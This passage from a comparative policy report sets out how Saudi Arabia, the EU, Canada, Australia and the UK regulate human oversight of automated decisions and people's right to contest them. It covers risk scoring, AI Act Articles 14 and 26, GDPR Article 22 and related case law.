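| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

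Scores of 1–2 are graded low, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high and 16 catastrophic. Only one of the sixteen combinations scores 16. A 45% annual chance of a catastrophe scores 12, so it is graded high, not catastrophic. A 0.9% annual chance scores 4, the same as a trivial harm that is almost certain to happen. If a hundred systems each carried that 0.9% risk, the country could expect nearly one catastrophe a year, even though each risk would be graded medium.

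SDAIA's formula differs from UNESCO's final human determination, which applies to decisions that are hard to reverse, however unlikely a mistake is. The formula treats difficulty of repair as one part of impact, and a low probability can offset it. The 2023 clause on irreparable effects still applies alongside the score.

Human review can also distort the risk assessment. An organisation can rate a risk as less likely because a person checks the outputs, but if that person approves whatever the system suggests, the real likelihood is higher than the recorded one. Assessors can note this problem under the over-reliance category, though a careless assessor can rate over-reliance as rare.

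The scores also apply to individual risks rather than to whole systems, as the 2023 risk tiers do, so one system can have several different scores.

#### From score to decision

After scoring a risk, an organisation can change or stop the system, add safeguards, shift part of the risk to a supplier or insurer, or accept it within agreed limits. Transferring a risk by contract doesn't remove the organisation's own governance duties, so a hospital keeps them when it buys a diagnostic tool from a vendor. Each safeguard needs an owner, a timeline and a measure of success. The organisation then checks the remaining risk and formally decides whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.

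That last step puts a human in command. It also strengthens accountability compared with the 2023 text, because the record should show who was responsible for the safeguard that failed. A human is in the loop for individual decisions only if the organisation chose that arrangement in the first phase.

SDAIA's appendix works through one example, in which a government agency uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help staff write internal reports, memos, meeting summaries and first drafts. The level of automation is low, and a person reviews every output before use. The model runs on internal or approved government infrastructure, and staff may enter only non-sensitive, unclassified information. Even so, the appendix identifies eight risks and rates them all medium.

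Gowling WLG takes this as evidence of how a careful process can document an apparently low-stakes tool. The example also shows how poorly the scale distinguishes between risks. Seven of the sixteen combinations are rated medium, so a writing aid with full human review gets the same rating as a rare catastrophe. Human oversight is also easy in this example, because the reviewer asked for the draft and presumably knows the subject. An official checking a computer's assessment of a stranger's application has much less information to work with.

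In September 2026, SDAIA presented the framework to more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private bodies (Elshaeri, 2026, *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*). Akhbaar24's launch coverage called it a guidance reference, which makes it soft law. Gowling WLG still expects its accountability principles to shape future enforcement and liability decisions.

### The draft Responsible AI Policy

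The draft Responsible AI Policy would change much more. SDAIA consulted on it from 3 April to 3 May 2026 through Istitlaa, the government's consultation platform. The policy would cover government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) sets out the powers SDAIA would gain, several of which would fill gaps in the 2023 Principles.

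| Subject | 2023 Principles | Draft policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Voluntary | Required of private firms that develop, operate or deploy AI, with a certificate renewed each year |
| Who assigns the risk tier | In practice, the organisation itself | SDAIA sets the classification and publishes a register of systems by risk level |
| Releasing a high-risk system | Assessments, with no body named to carry them out | Only after SDAIA accredits the safety reports and technical test results |
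| The top tier | "Unacceptable", not permitted | "Critical", release prohibited |
| Power to stop a system | The organisation's own | SDAIA could also suspend critical or high-risk systems |
| After a breach | No penalty | "Deterrent measures" against providers |

Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and for organisations in high-risk sectors. The consultancy Access Partnership, in *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), also mentions audits for high-risk systems and ethics labels linked to the maturity of an organisation's compliance. The labels seem to be a successor to the 2023 badges.

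Digital Policy Alert reports that the draft calls for each organisation to have one or more "protection representatives", who would monitor systems and apply safety guardrails. An evaluator would be responsible for compliance and periodic reviews, and an AI office would monitor compliance and report to SDAIA. The 2023 text doesn't provide for the compliance officer to report directly to the regulator. Organisations would also have to train developers and employees, document each system's life cycle and record incidents.

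They would have to monitor their systems continuously and, according to Digital Policy Alert, send SDAIA periodic safety reports on high-risk systems, covering performance, incidents and repairs. Developers would have to build in features that help users understand a system's outputs and how it reaches decisions.

All of this is human oversight of systems rather than of individual decisions. The protection representatives monitor systems at best (on the loop), and SDAIA's officials would decide whether a system can be released. Neither Digital Policy Alert nor Access Partnership reports any rule that a person must approve a particular kind of decision, or any right for an affected person to have one reviewed. Al-Shahrani told Asharq Al-Awsat that autonomous AI agents now make it necessary to have human oversight of high-risk decisions, clear chains of responsibility and emergency stop mechanisms,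 but he didn't present these as rules in force.

SDAIA does not appear to have adopted the policy. The OECD's policy database, in its entry *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), listed it as "Proposed or under development" on 8 September 2026. On 1 December, Digital Policy Alert's timeline still ended with the close of the consultation, and its status line was "processing consultation". The OECD entry also classes the policy as binding and describes "early outcomes", as if it were already running, but "binding" probably refers to its intended force. Even after adoption, enforcement would depend on supporting regulations, standards and compliance mechanisms, which are expected to follow, according to the OECD entry.

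### What is enforceable now

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law, according to CMS. Despite its name, the draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 concerns "data embassies", which would let foreign entities store data in the kingdom under their own law. The communications regulator's guide to AI adoption for technology companies (2026) is explicitly non-binding, though it states that existing laws still apply to them. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) cover the security of AI systems rather than who makes the decisions.

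Al-Shahrani told Asharq Al-Awsat that the developer and the operator, not the intelligent system, bear legal responsibility for harm. This goes further than the Arabic text of the 2023 Principles, where the responsibility is only moral. But an injured person would still need a law to sue under, because a spokesman's statement doesn't create a legal claim.

CMS identifies the Personal Data Protection Law as SDAIA's main means of enforcement for AI. The law gives people the right to be informed, to see their data and to have it corrected or destroyed, but no general right to refuse an automated decision or have a person reconsider it.

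The law's Implementing Regulation, issued in September 2023, contains the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations that rely on consent must obtain explicit consent for any processing of credit data and for decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. Organisations that make automated decisions on a continuing or large scale must also assess the impact in writing. In April 2025, SDAIA consulted on amendments to the regulation intended to clarify procedures and support enforcement, according to Alkhafji News (2025).

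If the Austrian phone dispute had happened in Riyadh, the operator would normally have needed the customer's explicit consent before software alone rejected her on her credit data. It could have obtained that consent with a box on the application form, and she might well have gone without the contract if she had refused to tick it. By ticking it, she would have known that a machine was deciding, but she would have had no right to ask for a person instead. She could have had wrong data corrected, but this would not have helped if the scoring method was at fault.

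The law doesn't always require consent. It also permits processing to carry out an agreement that the person has already made, so an operator might argue that it can cut off an existing customer automatically without asking. The rule also covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. Having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal may be enough to exempt the decision, though the consent rule for credit data would still apply.

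## The European Union: human oversight as a legal duty for high-risk systems

Through its 2024 AI Act, the EU tries to ensure that human oversight is more than an employee clicking "confirm". Developers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use these systems will have to appoint competent people to oversee them. Neither duty applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed both in 2026, and the earlier of the new start dates is 2 December 2027.

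The argument for this approach is that a reviewer's options depend on how the developer designed the system. If a phone company receives a credit score with no reasons attached and no way to enter a different result, even a conscientious employee can only accept it or guess. The developer created that situation, perhaps years earlier, so a rule that applies only to the phone company comes too late.

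The main argument for making human oversight a legal duty is that explanations, override functions and trained staff are expensive, and a company that pays for them voluntarily has to compete with companies that don't. The Gulf states have preferred soft law, and *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) reports concerns that this leads to uneven enforcement and "ethicswashing", meaning lofty declarations with little action behind them.

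### From a voluntary list to a statute

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements. The first is human agency and oversight, where agency means that users can make their own informed choices about a system. The seventh is accountability, which includes audits and redress for harm.

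The experts wrote that keeping a human in the loop, able to intervene in every decision cycle, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and they accepted a human on the loop or in command as alternatives. They added that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

After a pilot with more than 350 participants, the group turned the requirements into questions in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2020). Companies were meant to check whether they had trained the people overseeing a system, had a procedure to guard against over-reliance, and had a stop button or similar procedure that could safely abort an operation. The Saudi checklist of 2023 has very similar items on over-reliance and shutdown. Companies faced no penalty under either checklist for answering "no".

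The AI Act has counterparts to all three questions, and its preamble cites the seven requirements as the experts' non-binding work. The binding rules are narrower. The Act has four risk tiers, which resemble the Saudi ones, and its oversight duties apply only to "high risk" systems.

The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. The first applies to products such as lifts and toys that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, when the AI is the product or a safety component of it. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

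### What the developer must build

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The consolidated version in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs, and the 2026 amendments changed none of them. In the Act, "provider" covers both the developer and a company that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name.

Article 14(1) requires the developer to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. This is a stronger word than any in the Saudi text, under which having somebody on call could be enough even for irreparable decisions. On a natural reading, Article 14 requires more than a person on call who can't understand the output or can't act in time.

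Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It is therefore an extra safeguard, and a developer can't use a human reviewer to excuse an unreliable model.

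Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Developers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers give examples of what to build in where appropriate: operating limits that the system cannot override, and responsiveness to the human operator.

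Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The developer must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on;
3. interpret the output correctly;
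4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For a credit score, this might mean that an employee knows the model performs badly on people with short credit histories, sees which factors lowered a score, and can accept the customer anyway. If refusals suddenly doubled, the employee could halt the system and send applications to colleagues. The "safe state" matters more for machines that move, since cutting the power to a surgical robot halfway through an incision would be unsafe.

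None of the five abilities requires the overseer to approve decisions in advance. The system may issue a refusal before anyone reviews it, as long as the overseer can reverse it. A human on the loop is therefore enough for Article 14 in most cases, and the developer and the deployer decide whether the risks call for a human in the loop.

The second ability differs from the others because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe automation bias as a concept from outside the law and examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it. The developer has to enable awareness of the bias, but none of the deployer's duties mention it, even though the deployer sets the workload and decides whether staff need permission to disagree with the machine. Awareness is also a modest goal, since an employee with sixty files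 left at four o'clock may know about automation bias and still follow the score. Experiments on overseers give little reason to think that a warning corrects the bias.

A regulator would also struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses Article 14 as its key example of a requirement that is hard to check with traditional compliance testing. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and works, but would need an experiment with real staff and planted errors to find out whether overseers use it when they should.

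### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 does require a human in the loop for one type of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, software might match faces in station footage against a list of suspects.

Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees the first one's "yes" is likely to agree with it. The system's logs must identify the people who checked the match, so after a wrongful stop there would be at least two names on record. This makes the rule one of the clearest on accountability in the Act.

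The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police forces and border agencies are obvious users of the technology and a false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their liberty. Under Article 26, police still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, so at least one person must be involved.

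### What the deployer must add

Even a well-designed override is useless if the only person overseeing the system is a junior employee who is afraid to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the duties of deployers, requires them to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The Act requires human overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements exclude different kinds of people who would review in name only. Authority, for example, rules out a clerk who has to ask a manager before departing from a score. Support is the vaguest of the four, but it could reasonably include enough time for each case. The Act sets no minimum for any of them, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff. How strict the duty is will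 depend on how regulators and courts interpret "necessary".

Article 13 requires the developer to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. If a credit agency's instructions required a trained analyst to review scores near the cut-off, a lender that skipped the review would be breaking the law. The deployer has less to follow when the developer's instructions lack detail.

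Deployers must monitor the system while they use it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. They must keep any of its logs that they control for at least six months, and they must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. When an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about people, the deployer must inform those people that it is in use.

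SDAIA sets no standard of competence or support for its "authorised users". Once the EU's oversight duty applies, a European deployer that appoints an unqualified overseer could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### The separate right in data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR is older, having applied since May 2018, and does not depend on risk tiers or on whether the software counts as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

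A company may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

The EU rule makes decisions contestable. A phone company in Vienna that relied on consent would still have to give a refused customer access to a person able to reconsider the refusal, which the Saudi rule doesn't require.

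As with the Saudi consent rule, the obvious way around Article 22 is to add an employee who approves whatever the system recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance revised in 2018, under which human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26 of the AI Act uses almost the same words. The guidance isn't binding, but the Court of Justice has since gone further in one important respect.

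The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information, and the applicant wanted to know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only prepared information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court rejected this in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The Court's reasoning was largely practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which would not have made a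 decision, or from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

After SCHUFA, Article 22 applies to a credit agency's score even if a bank employee signs the refusal, provided the employee nearly always follows the score. The ruling is a rare case in which automation bias, or something very like it, has a direct legal consequence. It applies only when the lender draws "strongly" on the score. A lender that weighs the score against other evidence takes its own decision, and the Court set no numerical threshold between the two situations. The Court also doubted whether the German statute on scoring was a valid exception to Article 22, but left the point to the German court.

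Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR partly fill each other's gaps. Article 14 will cover systems that only make recommendations, which Article 22 mostly does not, but it regulates design and gives a refused customer no right to a human review. Article 22 gives that right but does not require anyone to build a system the reviewer can understand.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

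The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new start would depend on when technical standards and other support were ready, as *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (Borg Bugeja, 2026) explains. The duties would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that this support was in place, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made those latest dates the fixed start dates. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

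| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | Unchanged |
| AI Act bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with one new ban from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a short delay for marking the output of older generative systems |
| Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
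| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Few of the AI Act's rules now in force require a person to take part in a decision. One applies when police use live facial recognition in public places under an exception to the Act's ban. In that case, police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main protection for the refused phone customer.

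Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in parallel that companies be able to use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin only once Parliament has settled its own position.

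The Omnibus could also soften Article 14 for products. A new clause lets the Commission limit some requirements for high-risk systems, including those on oversight, where product safety law already offers equal or better protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which systems and requirements this covers.

### Standards and guidance on Article 14

Harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, will determine much of what "effectively" means in practice. Developers do not have to follow them, but a system that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

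The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard appeared that month. It covers developers' quality management, including a framework of responsibilities for managers and staff, so it is more relevant to accountability than to oversight.

The oversight standard is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists three categories of oversight measure: continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. Separate sections cover overseers' reaction time, overload, and cases where intervening in real time is technically infeasible. The drafters therefore expect some high-risk systems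 to act too fast for anyone to stop them.

The draft has a section on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it, so it could end up stricter than Article 14. For biometric identification, its sections cover topics such as technical measures to prevent unreviewed matches and the independence of reviewers.

Until the standard is final, companies have to rely on unofficial or national help. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a practical guide to human oversight, which it intends to update as the standards develop. The Commission's guidance has so far addressed which systems are high-risk. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 are explicitly non-binding, and it promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements (European Commission, 2026).

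Standards bodies are private organisations, and their choices about AI standards will determine how much protection people get. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The systems that the duty leaves out

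"Most AI systems pose limited to no risk", according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, so critics can object that the Act imposes no oversight duty on most systems. Even a system with a use listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares the ground for an assessment. The developer makes that judgement itself, but must document and register it and show the documents to the authorities on request. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

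The best argument for limiting the duty to high-risk systems is that human attention is scarce. If the law required an overseer for every spam filter and film recommendation, companies would hire people to click "confirm", and the habit of approving without review would spread to high-risk systems. UNESCO and the Saudi authority also reserve their strictest clauses for grave decisions.

A system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which should cover most credit scores and CV-ranking tools. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk tier, because its purpose and area of use stay the same. Otherwise, a developer could have avoided the duty of effective oversight by adding a reviewer who did little. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* adds that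 general-purpose AI, such as a large language model, can count as high-risk if its maker doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

This reply works for decisions about individuals, where Article 22 of the GDPR also applies whatever the risk tier. It is less convincing for systems that can cause harm without making decisions. A general chatbot that gives someone bad medical advice may be subject only to the transparency rules, which do not require human oversight.

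Other critics think the Act already demands too much. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the burden on high-risk systems is excessive, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time. She has a point about the delay, since companies will face the same Article 14 in 2027 that they would have faced in 2026.

The most serious gap is that high-risk systems on the market before the new dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 notes that this test applies to each type and model. Only systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. If a credit agency launched a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, it would not have to provide an override button, and a lender using the model would have no duty under Article 26 to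 appoint a competent overseer.

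## Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States: the right to challenge a decision

When a lender has no competent overseer, the customers it refuses have to rely on the European right against solely automated decisions and ask for a person to review the refusal. Governments in Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have given more weight to this second kind of protection, called recourse, which lets affected people challenge a decision and get it corrected. However, most of their rules bind public bodies, not companies.

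Part of the argument for putting recourse ahead of monitoring is that the person refused may know things that the employee monitoring automated refusals does not. The employee sees a score and perhaps a few factors behind it, while the person refused may know, for example, that the unpaid bill on file belongs to a cousin with the same name, and has good reason to take the time to prove it.

Reviewing only the decisions that people appeal also leaves more time for each case. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. An employee who checks every refusal for six minutes needs 100 hours. If 50 claimants appeal instead, the same 100 hours allow two hours for each appeal, which is enough to read the file and phone the claimant.

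But if only 20 of those 50 appeals come from people whom the software wrongly refused, 80 wrong refusals stand even if the review corrects all 20. People who are ill or unsure of the language may be the least likely to appeal. Appeals also don't correct wrongly approved loans, because nobody appeals against being approved. And they come too late when the harm is irreversible, so in those cases UNESCO wants a human to decide beforehand.

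### Canada: four levels, and a human decision at the top two

Canada's federal government uses both methods, depending on the size of the impact. Its departments have had to apply the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* to all new systems since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, can impose consequences on institutions and individual officials who don't comply.

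The Directive covers any system that makes or helps to make an administrative decision about a client, meaning a decision that affects the client's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision. By contrast, whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies mostly depends on whether the decision was "solely" automated.

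Each system gets one of four impact levels. The table follows the wording in force from April 2023.

| Level | Impact | Typical duration | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little to none | Reversible and brief | Software alone | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | Nobody in particular |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A human makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
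| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, people must also intervene at specific points in the process. This requires human involvement in decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse, which is almost exactly the threshold that UNESCO adopted for final human determination more than two years after Canada launched the Directive. Canada's version includes a procedure for determining which decisions qualify.

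That procedure is a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the department fills in and publishes before launch. Under the Secretariat's published scoring method, the answers produce a percentage, and Level III starts at 51%. A department that earns at least 80% of the available marks for reducing risk gets 15% off its impact score. A system that scored 58% would then drop to about 49%, which is Level II, and the department could let the software decide alone. The reduction rewards useful precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias, but it also lets a department use them in place of a human decision-maker.

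The recourse requirement applies at every level. The responsible official, normally an assistant deputy minister, must provide clients with "any applicable recourse options that are available to them". Because this covers only "available" options, a department must tell people about existing appeals but need not create new ones. A refused applicant may be able to go to a tribunal, or may have only the Federal Court, which generally reviews whether the decision was reasonable and doesn't make a new one.

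The duty to explain does more to help people challenge a decision. For low-impact systems, departments can publish a general explanation of common results. For higher-impact systems, they must give any client who loses a benefit or service a meaningful explanation of that decision, including any recourse available. Departments that buy proprietary software must keep the right to test it, so a vendor's trade secrets shouldn't prevent an investigation.

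The government last amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the changes lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, but no change to the rule on human decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, still says a human must make the final decision at the top two levels, though it cites the 2023 text. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada. The Directive is therefore fully in force as of December 2026.

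It doesn't cover systems in test environments, officers of Parliament such as the Auditor General, provincial governments or private firms. The law firm Blakes (2026) describes Canadian law for the private sector as a patchwork. Quebec goes furthest, requiring an organisation to tell people when it has made a decision about them exclusively by automated processing of their personal information. On request, the organisation must explain the main factors, and the person can put their case to someone "capable of reviewing" the decision.

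Quebec sets no threshold of importance, so the duty applies to a refused refund as well as a refused job. But the word "exclusively" leaves much the same loophole as "solely" in the Saudi rule, a problem the Directive doesn't have.

A refused phone customer in Montreal might not benefit in any case, because telecommunications companies come under federal privacy law. The government introduced Bill C-36 to replace that law on 15 June 2026. The bill was at second reading on 16 November, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026). An earlier bill that included a separate AI statute died in January 2025, and Bill C-36 does not contain one.

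Bill C-36 would apply to predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, as long as they could have a legal or similarly significant effect, so it would cover a credit score that an employee merely follows. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* describes a duty to explain, while Mondaq's *Ottawa Tables Long-awaited Federal Privacy Reform Legislation* says firms would also have to disclose "means for individuals to challenge decisions". Neither mentions a right to a new decision by a human.

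### Australia: contestability as a principle of its own

Australia's AI Ethics Principles, published in November 2019, are voluntary. They are unusual in making contestability a separate principle from accountability. The seventh of the eight principles, contestability, calls for "a timely process to allow people to challenge the use or outcomes" of an AI system when it significantly affects a person, community, group or environment. The eighth, accountability, covers who should answer for the system at each phase of its life and includes human oversight.

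Separating contestability from oversight matters because a company could appoint an excellent overseer who reports to its managers and still give customers no way to challenge a decision. If contestability were only one aspect of oversight, the company could argue that the overseer was enough. The government's notes on the seventh principle also call for enough access to the information the algorithm used, and the inferences it drew, to make a challenge effective. SDAIA's complaints procedure, by contrast, comes under transparency and does not require anyone to reconsider the decision.

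The principles appeared in the same month that the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income under Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that billed welfare recipients for money many did not owe.

Australian guidance has since moved towards oversight. In September 2024 the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", one of which was a process for affected people to challenge AI use or outcomes. The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption, replaced it in October 2025 with the shorter Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices:

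1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The guidance still has a heading for human control but no longer has one for the right to challenge a decision. Advice on letting people raise concerns remains within the other practices, so the change may be mostly editorial. But a small business that reads only the six headings would not learn that its customers should be able to contest a result. Like the principles, the guidance is voluntary.

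Australians have enforceable recourse against their government, because the Administrative Review Tribunal can reconsider many federal decisions on their merits, whether or not software was involved. But *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how automation can interfere with this kind of right. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter offering to settle his debt for a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then demanded interest, arguing that the letter was a mistake. The majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, since no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The taxpayer wanted to keep the result, but the same reasoning could affect someone who wants to appeal against a fully automated result, because there may be no legal decision to challenge.

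For private firms in Australia, the closest rule to a right of challenge is a disclosure requirement. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they make using computer programs, if those decisions could significantly affect people's rights or interests. The requirement gives customers no way to contest a particular decision.

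### The United Kingdom: from a restriction to a right of reply

The British government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation set out five principles for regulators to apply within their existing powers: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Under the fifth, people should be able, "where appropriate", to contest an AI decision that is harmful or creates a material risk of harm. The government said in the paper that its approach would not create new rights or new routes to redress at that stage. The principles remain soft law, so a person who wants to contest a decision has to rely on a right in other law.

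Civil servants have more detailed advice in the AI Playbook for the UK Government, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. The fourth of its ten principles is "You have meaningful human control at the right stages". Under this principle, people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. The Playbook says that nobody can approve each answer from a live chatbot, so control has to come at other stages, such as testing before launch. The Playbook is guidance, and a member of the public cannot sue a department for ignoring it.

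In the UK, the enforceable right to challenge a decision is in data protection law, which applies to companies as well as public bodies. Parliament amended that law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received royal assent on 19 June 2025 (Duckmanton, *Automated Decision Making*). The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, although some law firms say the Act came into force on royal assent.

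Britain inherited the EU's Article 22, which restricted significant automated decisions. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, an organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it offers safeguards. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government calling this a "more permissive framework".

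The safeguards require the organisation to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Someone who is still dissatisfied can complain to the organisation, then to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and can also go to court, according to the ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*.

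In a case like the Austrian phone dispute, a British operator can now let software refuse a customer on an ordinary credit score without obtaining her explicit consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract. She can then insist that a person look at the case. If the arithmetic in the insurer example is roughly correct, this may be a sensible exchange for people who use the right. Those who don't reply to the refusal have lost a protection that used to apply without their asking.

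A decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement, so a token reviewer shouldn't count, as in the European guidance. Ministers can make regulations that define "meaningful" further, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for them. A loose definition would weaken the safeguards considerably, because a company with a token reviewer wouldn't have to provide them.

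The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). The statutory rights apply whether or not the guidance is final.

### The United States: a right in a white paper, and rules for agencies

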